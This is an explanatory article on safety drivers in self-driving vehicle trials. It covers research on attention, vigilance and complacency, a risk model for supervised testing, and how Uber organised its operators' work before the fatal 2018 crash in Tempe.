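# Safety drivers in autonomous vehicle trials: company instructions, job design and attention

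## What a safety driver does and what is in dispute

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in a self-driving test vehicle on public roads, watches the automated driving system (ADS) and takes control when it errs. The ADS is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate the vehicle without continuous human input. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detect objects around the car. Its software classifies them, predicts where they will move and plans a path. Any of these steps can go wrong while the system is in development, and the safety driver's job is to catch the error before it causes a collision.

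Companies decide what to tell safety drivers, how long to keep them at the wheel, what other tasks to give them and how closely to monitor them. Whether those decisions lead drivers to stop watching the road has been disputed since March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away.

### Supervised trials, driverless services and driver assistance

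SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, which cover the driver assistance that carmakers sell to the public, a human drives and the system helps. A Level 4 system performs the whole driving task under specified conditions, and a Level 5 system performs it under any conditions. The levels describe what a developer intends the system to do, so a prototype designed for Level 4 may still fail often.

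A supervised trial is a test on public roads in which the company relies on a person in the vehicle, the safety driver, to correct such failures. The safety driver is at work, and an employer has chosen the route, the software version, the length of the shift and the side tasks. By contrast, a customer using driver assistance drives her own car, with a product on general sale, where and for as long as she likes. In a driverless service, nobody in the car has a duty to intervene. The industry's own guidance, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), covers the testing of Level 4 and 5 systems but not driver assistance.

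The robotaxi that Uber is developing with the carmaker Lucid and the software developer Nuro has passed through several of these stages. Nuro began testing it on streets in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2025, with trained operators supervising each trip, according to Fox News' *Uber unveils a new robotaxi with no driver behind the wheel* (2026). Uber employees could book rides from April 2026, with safety drivers still behind the wheel, Electrek reported. California issues separate permits for testing without a driver and for carrying passengers with a driver present, and Nuro obtained both, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. In November 2026 the company began running some tests without a safety driver. Employees will be the first to ride in the driverless cars, and the partners expect to open the service to the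 public in early 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

Developers do much of their testing off public roads, where they can avoid the need for a safety driver. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine specialists at nine companies in six countries about how they test. The specialists use simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for rare or hazardous ones. They use proving grounds to test real sensors and vehicles under controlled conditions. They test on public roads because these expose the complete system to situations and interactions that a simulation may not represent well enough. They also use interventions as one measure when evaluating a system, so the safety driver is a source of data as well as a last safeguard. In some places, the law also requires human supervision. When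 Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers in China in 2022, Chinese rules required it in every public road test, whatever the level of automation.

### An ordinary shift

A safe test begins about an hour and a half before anyone starts the vehicle, according to a member of the test staff at Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends a briefing in which managers go through what has changed in the software since the crew's last test, the system's known limitations, the route, the weather and the procedure for an incident. The crew then walks round the vehicle and checks the tyres, windscreen, lights, batteries and sensors, which have to be clean and firmly mounted. In *DriverlessEd Chapter 5*, from the robotaxi company Motional, a director at the company compares this check with a pilot's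 walk round an aircraft and says that staff repeat it in the afternoon even if they drove the same car that morning.

The driver then engages the system and mostly watches. Some employers want hands on the wheel and others want them near it, according to the career guide Vault. Uber told its operators to "hover" over the steering wheel and brake pedal at all times, according to the *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* on the Tempe crash from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The driver also has to keep predicting what the software will do next. A manager at the shuttle operator May Mobility considered this a heavier mental load than driving, according to a press report carried by the NZ Herald.

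When drivers predict a problem, they take over by braking, steering or accelerating. For 23 of the 26 drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed, doing so shut off the automation. Engineers call the end of automated control a disengagement, whether the driver or the system causes it, but its definition varies. California's testing rules limit the term to failures of the technology and cases where safe operation requires the driver to take immediate control. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium avoids the term because people in the industry also use it when a driver switches the system off to take a break. The raw number of disengagements is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous moments occurred.

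Most shifts also involve tagging, which means recording noteworthy events or system errors for the engineers on a tablet or laptop during the drive. Uber's operators tagged errors and near misses on a tablet. According to the consultancy Advanced Fleet Management Consulting, a software technician rides in Waymo's test trucks and flags the moments when the human driver would have acted differently, and engineers review them overnight. After the drive, the crew has a debrief at the depot. The NTSB found that Uber's debriefs usually lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The consortium's debrief is fuller. The crew reports whether the test met its objectives, reviews anomalies and unfamiliar events, and makes sure that someone has documented every unplanned intervention.

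Companies have no common name for the person who does all this, and an outsider can learn little from the job title about how the employer has divided the work. Uber hired "vehicle operators" and, after the crash, replaced them with "mission specialists". When two people rode in its cars, the one in the passenger seat was the "co-pilot" or "event tagger". Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, carried "safety monitors" until the company began running some rides without them, according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*. SAE's term is "in-vehicle fallback test driver". Recruiters also use different titles. HireNata's *Autonomous Safety Driver's Needed* offers a "Level 3 Vehicle Operator" in San Francisco $29 an hour to operate and monitor vehicles for four to eight hours per shift. Workajobs' *Job Description* is for a "Safety Driver (Robo Taxi)" who also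 documents disengagements and incidents.

### Three different accusations

The claim that companies encourage their safety drivers to stop paying attention may mean that the instructions permit it, that the job makes it likely, or that nobody enforces the rules against it. Each meaning requires different evidence and a different remedy.

Instructions would permit inattention outright if they allowed drivers to relax on easy roads. A less obvious case is an instruction to do a task that takes the driver's eyes off the road. Uber required operators to be ready to take control at any moment and also to tag errors on a tablet, and from the autumn of 2017 one person did both. Uber's position was that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for a single operator. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the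 NTSB found that the driver in Tempe had not touched the tablet around the time of the crash. So the instruction did divide the operator's attention, but it does not explain that lapse. Proving that a company's instructions permitted inattention requires their actual wording, from manuals, training slides, supervisors' messages or the testimony of people who took the course. An instruction to intervene late, so that engineers can see how the software performs, is a separate matter. It raises the takeover threshold (how dangerous or wrong a situation must be before the driver acts), which means the driver has to watch more closely.

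The claim about job design can be true even if the instructions are good, because an employer can tell drivers to stay alert and then give them work in which few people could. One recruiter on JobTarget advertises for applicants who are comfortable driving six to eight hours a day and have an "ability to stay focused for long periods". The recruiter treats sustained attention as a quality of the applicant, but it may depend at least as much on the roster. Settling the matter would require measuring drivers' attention when they work alone and in pairs, on familiar and new routes, and for short and long stints.

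A few small measurements of roughly this sort exist. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) followed seven safety drivers lap by lap. All seven showed regular attention on the first lap. Two maintained it, four moved between regular and low, and one dropped to low and stayed there. The researchers suggest that growing confidence in the vehicle may explain the decline. That fits the claim, but seven people is a very small sample, and an employer cannot learn from comparing early and later laps how much a second crew member or a shorter stint would have helped.

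Uber banned hand-held phones in its test vehicles, hung posters about the ban beside the drivers' lounge and made dismissal the penalty. Managers could enforce the ban by checking footage from the camera that faced the driver. The NTSB reported that they did so infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber recorded only the checks that found an infraction, so it could not document how often managers checked. To show that it enforces a rule, a company also needs logs of checks that found nothing, along with disciplinary files and samples of footage.

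All three claims can be true of one company, and much of the dispute over the Tempe crash is about how much weight each deserves. The NTSB named as probable cause the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (insufficient monitoring of a system that seldom fails) as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argues that this order should be reversed. He says the driver had completed the same route 72 times without incident and a loss of vigilance was inevitable, so the fault lay in the job. "Inevitable" is a strong claim, since nobody measured the loss of vigilance. Uber's operators had driven that loop thousands of times between them, but the company rarely reviewed its footage and could hardly have known how many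 of them were watching the road.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Most training manuals are secret. The driver in the Tempe crash had signed a non-disclosure agreement with her employment papers. Eight months after the crash, Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018) described the job as regulated by the testing companies themselves. By contrast, the *Vehicle Safety Procedures* of a University of Illinois laboratory are online, including the words that the safety driver and the look-out shout to each other before the vehicle moves. But that look-out stands outside the vehicle, and procedures for such a set-up are little guide to a ten-hour shift in city traffic.

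Accident investigators get the most access to a company's internal information. The NTSB obtained Uber's duty lists, shift patterns, training programme and disciplinary rules, and it interviewed operators. Uber's head of system safety was also a member of the investigation's operations group, which helped the group get facts efficiently but gave the company a say in how it assembled them. Press summaries of such reports need checking against the originals. For example, IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that Uber admitted it never carried out any drug checks, but the NTSB found that Uber had tested some recruits before they started work, although none who joined after May 2017.

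Interviews with drivers cover what the documents miss, but they have limits. Chu and colleagues spoke to people from eight companies and withheld the companies' names, so readers cannot match a complaint to an employer. Of their 26 drivers, 24 said that supervising an automated car took much more attention than driving, and few reported that their attention ever fell. The researchers did not rule out that drivers were unwilling to admit neglecting their duty. Song and colleagues interviewed nine engineers, testers, researchers and managers about test evidence rather than safety drivers' working conditions.

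Material from the industry is plentiful but mostly describes intentions. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance is voluntary and amounts to a list of what member companies agreed a careful operator would do. It suggests that US states with concerns ask companies for a summary of their training, which would help if the states published the summaries. Company blogs dwell on checklists and briefings. Job advertisements give hours and duties, but not what happens to a driver who looks at a phone. Companies rarely release operating data, which could show whether drivers keep watching. In the trial behind *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024), the shuttle's manufacturer refused to disclose this data even to the researchers, who had to rely on what the safety operators had noticed.

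Uber is the best-documented employer of safety drivers because one of its cars killed someone. A company with worse practices that had avoided a fatal crash by luck would not have left a comparable record, and neither would a company that did the job well.

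## Why attention falls when a person supervises a car that rarely fails

Psychologists distinguish three reasons a safety driver can miss an error, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detecting rare signals the longer people watch for them, and it affects even those who are trying hard. Automation complacency occurs when people stop checking a system that seldom fails, though they may be wide awake. Passive fatigue is tiredness from monotony and having too little to do, and it can make people drowsy even after a good night's sleep.

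### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more contacts as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a blank-faced clock whose pointer moved one step every second but, at rare and irregular moments, jumped two. Participants watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that detection fell most in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

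He also found ways to prevent the decline. People kept up their performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if the experimenter told them after each signal whether they had caught it. A safety driver mostly lacks such feedback. If the car drifts towards a cyclist and corrects itself while the driver is looking elsewhere, nobody in the car may ever know it happened.

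Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people to watch the automation and handle whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Drawing on Mackworth's result, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She added that operators lose skills they rarely use, but have to take over in unusual situations that call for more skill than normal. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

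The half-hour limit was measured with a blank clock face, and driving offers far more to look at. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether attention declines there too. Their participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and had to watch the road for hazards that the automation might not handle. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly as it went on, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, which agrees with what safety drivers in China told Chu and colleagues about the attention that supervising takes.

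The same researchers differed slightly, at least in tone, about how much they had shown. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), published after a further experiment, DeLucia said that the results suggested people's difficulty in monitoring over time "extends to monitoring an automated car", while Greenlee said that drivers have to stay alert until automated systems are completely reliable, and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". DeLucia's wording is safer because a simulator can show that people miss more hazards late in a session, but not how often drivers miss them on public roads, where a missed hazard may kill someone.

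### Expecting the system to cope

The standard experiment on complacency used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave 40 people four 30-minute sessions. The participants manually kept a moving target centred and managed the aircraft's fuel, while an automated routine monitored the system gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, and the participants had to catch it.

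Some participants monitored a routine whose reliability stayed constant, either high or low, while others monitored one whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures. When people then had only the monitoring task to do, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

So complacency depended on having something else to do. Participants with three tasks seem to have moved their attention to the two that visibly needed it, and they did so more readily when the automation behaved consistently. A safety driver who tags errors on a tablet is in a similar position. The result also suggests that frequent software changes may keep a driver checking, because the car behaves a little differently each week. But this would only work if the driver knew about the changes. Otherwise,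 the driver might trust this week's software at a junction because last week's handled it well.

Drivers may lose attention even without side tasks. Greenlee and colleagues' participants had nothing to do except watch, and their detection of hazards still fell. One possible explanation is that an out-of-range gauge on a small screen is easier to spot than a hazard among ordinary traffic. Another is that complacency and the vigilance decrement are separate problems, and taking away the tablet prevents only one of them.

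Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, wrote that workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how clearly it displays its state all influence how people monitor it. They used the term "automation abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. The term fits a safety driver's job well, because the driver does whatever the software can't, and that changes with every release.

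Trust also depends on how recently the automation failed, according to the slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation* by Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force. If failures are rare, the last one was probably a long time ago. Endsley expects people who oversee automation to fail much too often because they lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is around them and what it is about to do. A driver may choose to answer a message on a quiet road, or their attention may drift unintentionally.

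Eye tracking gives some idea of where drivers' attention goes. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tested 34 people in a driving simulator. The car could drive itself but sometimes asked them to take over, and they had no side tasks. When they drove by hand, their eyes stayed consistently on the road, but under automation they spent longer looking at a built-in tablet. In an earlier experiment that Cai and colleagues cite, Pipkorn and colleagues found that the share of gaze on the road fell from 75.4% in manual driving to 41.2% in automated driving.

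These figures measure gaze, which is only a rough guide to attention, because a driver can look through the windscreen without taking anything in. The tablet in the simulator also displayed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so people who looked at it were in a sense monitoring the automation.

There is also evidence that looking away does less harm than expected. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), participants did visual side tasks of various lengths, then looked at a road scene and pressed a button as soon as they detected a hazard. How long their eyes had been off the road did not affect how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. The researchers concluded that an imminent hazard ahead captures attention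 automatically, without the person first having to rebuild a picture of the traffic.

Being able to spot a hazard at first glance helps only if the driver looks up early enough, and a driver who has no reason to look up may not. Safety drivers are there largely to catch what researchers call silent failures, in which the automation goes wrong without a warning. *Effect of NDRTs on Driver Behaviour Patterns During Silent Automation Failures*, an experiment on side tasks during such failures, suggests that drivers take up side tasks because of boredom, complacency and high trust, which gives them the impression that doing so is safe.

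### Too little to do

Passive fatigue involves a change in alertness, so researchers can look for it in brain activity as well as in behaviour. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) recorded scalp electrical activity in 23 people on a test track in Stuttgart. Each person completed three 17-minute rides in a converted VW Golf around a two-kilometre loop at up to 50 km/h. On one ride they drove by hand. On another they supervised a Level 2 system and had to step in if it failed. On the remaining ride they did not have to supervise because the car was at Level 3, meaning it drives itself under certain conditions and signals when it needs help.

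In the Level 3 ride, participants rated themselves 0.8 points sleepier on a nine-point scale than when they drove by hand. Their brain activity also showed more of the alpha rhythm that researchers associate with drowsiness. On a questionnaire scored out of 100, they rated their mental workload about 11 points lower than in the Level 2 ride and 14 points lower than in manual driving. According to the paper's abstract, participants were also sleepier at Level 3 than at Level 2, but the results establish a difference only from manual driving.

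The Level 2 ride is the most relevant to safety drivers because its instructions were closest to theirs. Figalová and colleagues found no difference between it and manual driving in workload, sleepiness or brain activity. Perhaps being told to supervise keeps people awake. But the experiment tested only 23 people, a small sample for detecting a modest effect, and 17 minutes is a small part of a shift. The experiment does show that researchers cannot assume findings about participants told to relax also apply to safety drivers, whose employers tell them to watch.

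Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, ran a longer trial with 40 people and a Renault Zoe prototype on a closed track in Australia. Participants first had half an hour of more varied automated driving, with videos to watch and three requests to take over. The safety driver then switched the videos off, and the car began seven identical three-minute laps. This was also a Level 3 set-up, in which participants could take their hands off the wheel as long as they stayed ready to respond to a takeover request.

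The participants' average sleepiness rose from 3.15 before the drive to 4.29 by the start of the fifth lap, on a scale where 9 is sleepiest. Many yawned, blinked slowly, fidgeted or leaned against the window. Some sat upright and scanned the road, including one who told the safety driver, "I won't trust the system." The average was still below the scale's midpoint, so most of them were bored and a little drowsy but not fighting sleep. Cockram and colleagues cite earlier work that found signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving.

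At the start of the sixth lap, 25 of the participants had a two-minute conversation with a voice agent that ran on a large language model. It asked what they could see around them and whether they had noticed any wildlife. They reported feeling less sleepy afterwards, and by the start of the last lap they rated themselves as more alert than the 15 who had ridden in silence. They gave that final rating about a minute after the conversation ended, so it doesn't show that the effect would last for an hour. Participants also rated their own sleepiness, and knowing that they had just had a conversation may have influenced their ratings.

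Other experiments had similar results. Cockram and colleagues describe a simulator study in which a trivia game and a human co-driver each delayed fatigue. In another, a recorded voice spoke to some drivers every three minutes during a half-hour drive, and they were less sleepy than drivers who didn't hear it. In a follow-up, drivers who heard the voice were 39% more likely to take over control successfully. One explanation is malleable attentional resource theory, according to which a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little and grows again when it demands more.

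A side task may relieve passive fatigue by giving the driver something to do, but Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency when people had other tasks. The voice agent partly avoided this problem because its questions were about the road. Classifying errors on a tablet takes the driver's eyes off the road. Rest breaks avoid the problem entirely, and Mackworth's results suggest that they also help with the vigilance decrement.

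### Google's trial with its own employees

In the autumn of 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, let employees from outside the team use its Lexus test vehicles on their commutes. Waymo describes the trial in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers drove onto the freeway themselves, then settled into a lane and switched on the automation. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention constantly and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do this, and they knew a camera was filming them.

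The volunteers liked the technology. One woman found that she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the volunteers did not pay attention as they had promised. While the car was travelling at 65 mph, one man turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone. Google attributed this to people trusting technology very quickly once they see that it works.

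In October 2017 Waymo showed reporters footage of employees napping, putting on makeup and using their phones in cars travelling at up to 56 mph, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). Waymo dated the footage to 2013. John Krafcik, its chief executive, called the findings "pretty scary" and said that people found it hard to take over because they had lost awareness of the context. He said that the company decided a couple of days after the napping incident to give up on technology that needed human intervention. The 2015 account does not match this one exactly and does not mention a nap. Krafcik joined in 2015, so he had not managed the events he described.

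Google's account does not give the number of participants or how many of them broke their promise. *Waymo*, a later summary from X, Google's former research division, refers to "a handful of Googlers". Google also had a commercial reason to tell the story, because it was explaining why it would not sell the kind of highway assistance its competitors sold. Still, the anecdotes embarrassed Google's own staff and came from its own cameras, so there is little reason to doubt them.

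Google's trial is good evidence against relying on a signed agreement to keep people attentive. The employees had clear instructions, had agreed to them in writing and knew that the company could see them, yet some still behaved as though they were passengers. Researchers have separately tested whether better-worded instructions work. The trial doesn't rule out other measures. The volunteers were commuters who wanted to get to the office, and Google describes no alarm that sounded when they looked away, no colleague in the next seat and no penalty.

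X said the lesson was that people could not reasonably be expected to pay attention throughout a ride and take back control at short notice. Google drew this conclusion about customers, but for years afterwards it continued to expect roughly the same thing of its paid safety drivers.

### Are safety drivers any different?

None of the experiments above measured the attention of working safety drivers. Figalová and colleagues recruited people with no experience of automated vehicles. Cockram and colleagues deliberately included drivers over 65, and their participants' average age was nearly 57. A trained safety driver sat beside each participant, but the researchers recorded the participant's sleepiness, not the safety driver's.

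There are reasons to expect professionals to do better. Employers select them and teach them what the system gets wrong. Supervising the car is their job rather than something they do while commuting, and they may lose that job if a manager catches them with a phone. They also face real danger, unlike a person in a simulator.

Other differences make it harder for safety drivers to stay attentive. The longest automated drive in these studies lasted about an hour, whereas safety drivers work whole shifts, sometimes on the same route for months. Experimenters also have to make hazards fairly frequent to have something to measure. Figalová and colleagues point out that critical situations occur relatively often in simulators but are unusual in ordinary traffic. A safety driver may therefore wait far longer for a hazard than any laboratory participant, and with much more experience of the system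 working well.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The lap-by-lap study of seven safety drivers shows that people in this job can be affected too. The laboratory findings are a sound basis for expecting safety drivers' attention to fall, but not for estimating how far it will fall.

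### How a better system can make a riskier trial

The number matters because of an argument by Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They treat the driver and the vehicle as a single system. The risk that the pair of them poses includes the product of two quantities:

**uncorrected failures per hour = dangerous ADS failures per hour × share of failures that the driver does not correct**

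A miss here is any error the driver fails to correct, whether by not noticing it, noticing it too late or doing the wrong thing. Koopman and Osyk argue that the share of errors missed is not fixed. If it were, every improvement in the software would make the trial safer. They argue that as the system matures and fails less often, it becomes harder for the driver to assure safety, and that the relationship is not linear.

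An invented example shows how this can go wrong. None of the figures in the table come from a real trial.

| Stage of development (invented) | Dangerous ADS failures | Share the driver misses | Uncorrected failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 per 100 hours | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Middle | 1 per 1,000 hours | 20% | 0.0002 |
| Late | 1 per 10,000 hours | 50% | 0.00005 |

Between the early and middle stages, the software comes to fail a tenth as often, but the trial becomes twice as dangerous because the share of failures the driver misses grows twentyfold. One failure gets past the driver every 5,000 hours instead of every 10,000. In general, the risk rises whenever the share of failures missed grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. If the driver in the middle stage had missed 5% of failures instead of 20%, the risk would have been half that of the early stage.

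A company may also drive more as its software improves. If its fleet goes from 1,000 hours a week in the early stage to 10,000 in the middle stage, the expected number of uncorrected failures rises from one every ten weeks to two every week. Most would probably not end in a collision, but the public would be exposed to twenty times as many failures each week, even though the engineers could truthfully report that the software had improved tenfold.

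In several situations, fewer failures do reduce the risk. Very early in development, the car may fail so often that the driver never relaxes, so each improvement makes the trial safer, although a car that needs rescuing every few seconds should not be on a public road. The essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* makes a similar point about cruise control, which drivers have to adjust every few miles, so they stay alert and rarely miss traffic slowing ahead. Very late in development, the risk has to fall whatever the driver does, because the driver cannot miss more failures than occur. In the invented example, once the system fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, the trial is safer than it was at the start even if the driver is asleep.

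Better software will make the trial safer if the company can keep the share of failures the driver misses roughly constant, through shorter stints, a second crew member or driver monitoring (cameras or sensors that detect where the driver is looking). A system that reliably detects its own errors and warns the driver early enough to respond will also make the trial safer. The driver may need more support as the system improves, so it is a mistake to treat the improvement as a reason to relax supervision, for example by removing the second person.

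How hard a car is to supervise depends on how it fails as well as how often. Koopman and Osyk propose that a company should make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its testing is acceptably safe. The company would have to show that the driver is alert and can respond in time, that the driver handles failures adequately, and that a person can supervise the system's pattern of failures. A car that hesitates at every roundabout fails more often than one that handles a thousand roundabouts perfectly and then pulls out in front of a lorry, but it is easier to supervise because the driver knows when to expect trouble.

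The model's weak point is the share of missed failures, which nobody has established for safety drivers. Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant reliability with variable reliability, not a failure every hour with a failure every month. To find out whether its trial will pass through the dangerous middle stage, and how bad that stage will get, a company would have to measure how the share its own drivers miss changes as failures become rarer. It could start by searching its recordings for dangerous errors that ended harmlessly and counting how many the driver had neither corrected nor reported.

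## How Uber set up the operator's job before the 2018 crash in Tempe

The Tempe investigation shows in detail how Uber organised its safety drivers' work, though nobody has published a figure for how many errors those drivers missed. Uber's testing division, the Advanced Technologies Group, did much of its road testing in Tempe. It had grown from 40 employees to more than 1,000 in about three years, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*.

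### Hiring, training and rules

Uber selected operators mainly on their driving records. Applicants had to be at least 21, and those under 23 needed three years' driving experience. They could have up to three minor traffic violations but no major ones in the previous three years, and no serious ones, such as drink-driving, in the previous seven. Uber also interviewed them, gave them a written test of driving knowledge and paid an outside firm to check for criminal convictions. None of these standards concerned the ability to monitor an automated vehicle for hours.

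The operator in the crash, who was 44, met the standards. She had two speeding violations in the three years before Uber hired her in June 2017, and a more serious violation from 2008 was too old to count. She had worked as an online content moderator and driven part-time for Uber's ride service.

The training course lasted at least three weeks. Trainees usually spent the first week in Pittsburgh, with three days in a classroom learning Uber's policies and values and two days getting used to driving the test vehicle manually. In the second week they drove on a closed course and on public roads. Uber put motorised dummies in their way, some on pedestrian crossings and some elsewhere, to teach them to scan for people and anticipate danger. They also learned how to operate the ADS, what its limitations were and how to tag errors. After a written exam and a driving test, they went back to their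 home base for a week with a mentor, who rode with them on public roads and decided whether they were ready.

Instructors told trainees to look out for erratic drivers and "stay vigilant to recognize these behaviors before they happen". Uber told the NTSB that it had designed the hovering posture, with hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, to promote vigilance as well as fast takeovers. The posture probably makes takeovers faster and may remind operators of their job, but an operator can hold it while looking at a screen.

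The exercise with the dummies shows that Uber had foreseen pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing, which operators told the NTSB they routinely encountered. Uber had not designed the ADS to expect these pedestrians and left operators to avoid them. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while the ADS was driving, so an attentive operator was the pedestrians' main protection.

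Uber banned operators from using hand-held phones, even to text or dial while stopped in traffic, but allowed them to use a mounted, hands-free device for official tasks such as navigation. Uber's three-level disciplinary scheme classed any physical use of a phone while operating a test vehicle as a "critical" infraction, as it did taking drugs, and the penalty was dismissal.

It is less clear how the operator learned this rule. The NTSB reported that Uber went over it with her in the week of 12 June 2017, but also that Uber hired her on 23 June and began her training on 5 July. She signed a general statement that she had read, understood and would follow the driver policies. Uber had no record that she had separately signed the phone policy or the disciplinary scheme, which the NTSB criticised because employers in the industry typically require separate acknowledgements. The missing signatures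 were probably a minor weakness, because Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the final report that the operator knew about the ban, and Google's volunteers had already shown that signing a rule does little to ensure that people follow it.

Tagging was the only routine task that took operators' eyes off the road, and Uber tried to keep it short. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that needed one or two touches, and Uber told operators to enter them as soon as it was safe. But whenever an operator took over from the ADS, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one to mark the situation as potentially hazardous and one to mark it as not. Uber asked operators to press one if possible. This is a bad moment to look at a screen even briefly, because the operator has just begun to drive and any hazard that prompted the takeover may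 still be there.

### Shifts and routes

Uber had 254 operators, 16 supervisors and 40 test vehicles in Tempe, or about 16 operators per supervisor and six per vehicle. It divided the operators into ten teams, whose shifts together covered 5 a.m. to 3.30 a.m. Eight teams worked five eight-and-a-half-hour shifts a week. The other two worked four longer shifts from Friday to Monday. The operator in the crash had asked to join the later of these two teams, which worked from 4 p.m. to 2.30 a.m. She had one half-hour break and two ten-minute breaks, which left just under ten hours of work.

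Operators cannot have spent most of that time at the wheel. Even if all 40 cars had been on the road for all the hours the shifts covered, with one person in each, the average operator would have driven only about 25 hours a week. This operator had logged 234 hours of driving, 152 of them with the ADS in control, in the little over eight months since her training began. That is six or seven hours a week, although Uber was still using two-person crews for part of that period, so she would have spent some shifts in the passenger seat.

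Uber let operators drive for up to ten hours in total and required a break after four and a half hours, though it recommended one every two and a half hours. These limits may prevent exhaustion, but in laboratory experiments people's attention starts to fall within the first half-hour. Uber had no fatigue policy. The NTSB found that the company's only communication about fatigue was an email to supervisors on 7 February 2018, less than six weeks before the crash, reminding them that operators who felt tired should not drive and could go home without penalty.

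Much of the testing took place on one of Uber's five routes in the area, an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe. Uber's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the automated driving system in control. The loop made up only 18% of her driving hours, or roughly 42 hours, though accounts of the crash often stress those 73 trips. The NTSB did not report how repetitive her other drives were.

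Operators also had reason to trust the car. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving test vehicles in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle ran into the test vehicle, usually from behind, and in two, a passer-by vandalised it. In one of the remaining two cases, the test vehicle hit a bent bollard, and in the other, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. These figures make the software look safer than it was, because operators had presumably prevented some collisions by taking over. But they would have given operators the impression that the danger came mostly from other drivers.

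### The second operator

When the operator joined Uber in the summer of 2017, two people rode in each test vehicle. The person in the driver's seat watched the road and prepared to take over. The person in the passenger seat tagged errors on a laptop, called out road signs, helped with navigation and kept in touch with the base. In September and October 2017, Uber switched to one operator per vehicle, who did both jobs. The operator in the Tempe crash moved to the new arrangement on 25 October.

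Uber cut its crews from two operators per car to one because its new tablet made tagging simpler and because smaller crews allowed it to run more cars. Running all 40 of its Tempe cars at once now took 40 operators instead of 80.

The NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a layer of protection. In the NTSB's view, the second operator, besides typing, could spot a hazard and act on it, and also served as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. A colleague's presence would have made it awkward for an operator to watch television.

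At about the same time, in November 2017, Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test vehicles to concentrate on development. This operator had picked up many Uber customers, the last of them in October. Within a few weeks, operators who had worked with a colleague beside them and sometimes a customer behind them were alone in the car. Conversation kept people more alert in the experiments on passive fatigue, so the change may have made it harder for operators to stay alert through a long evening.

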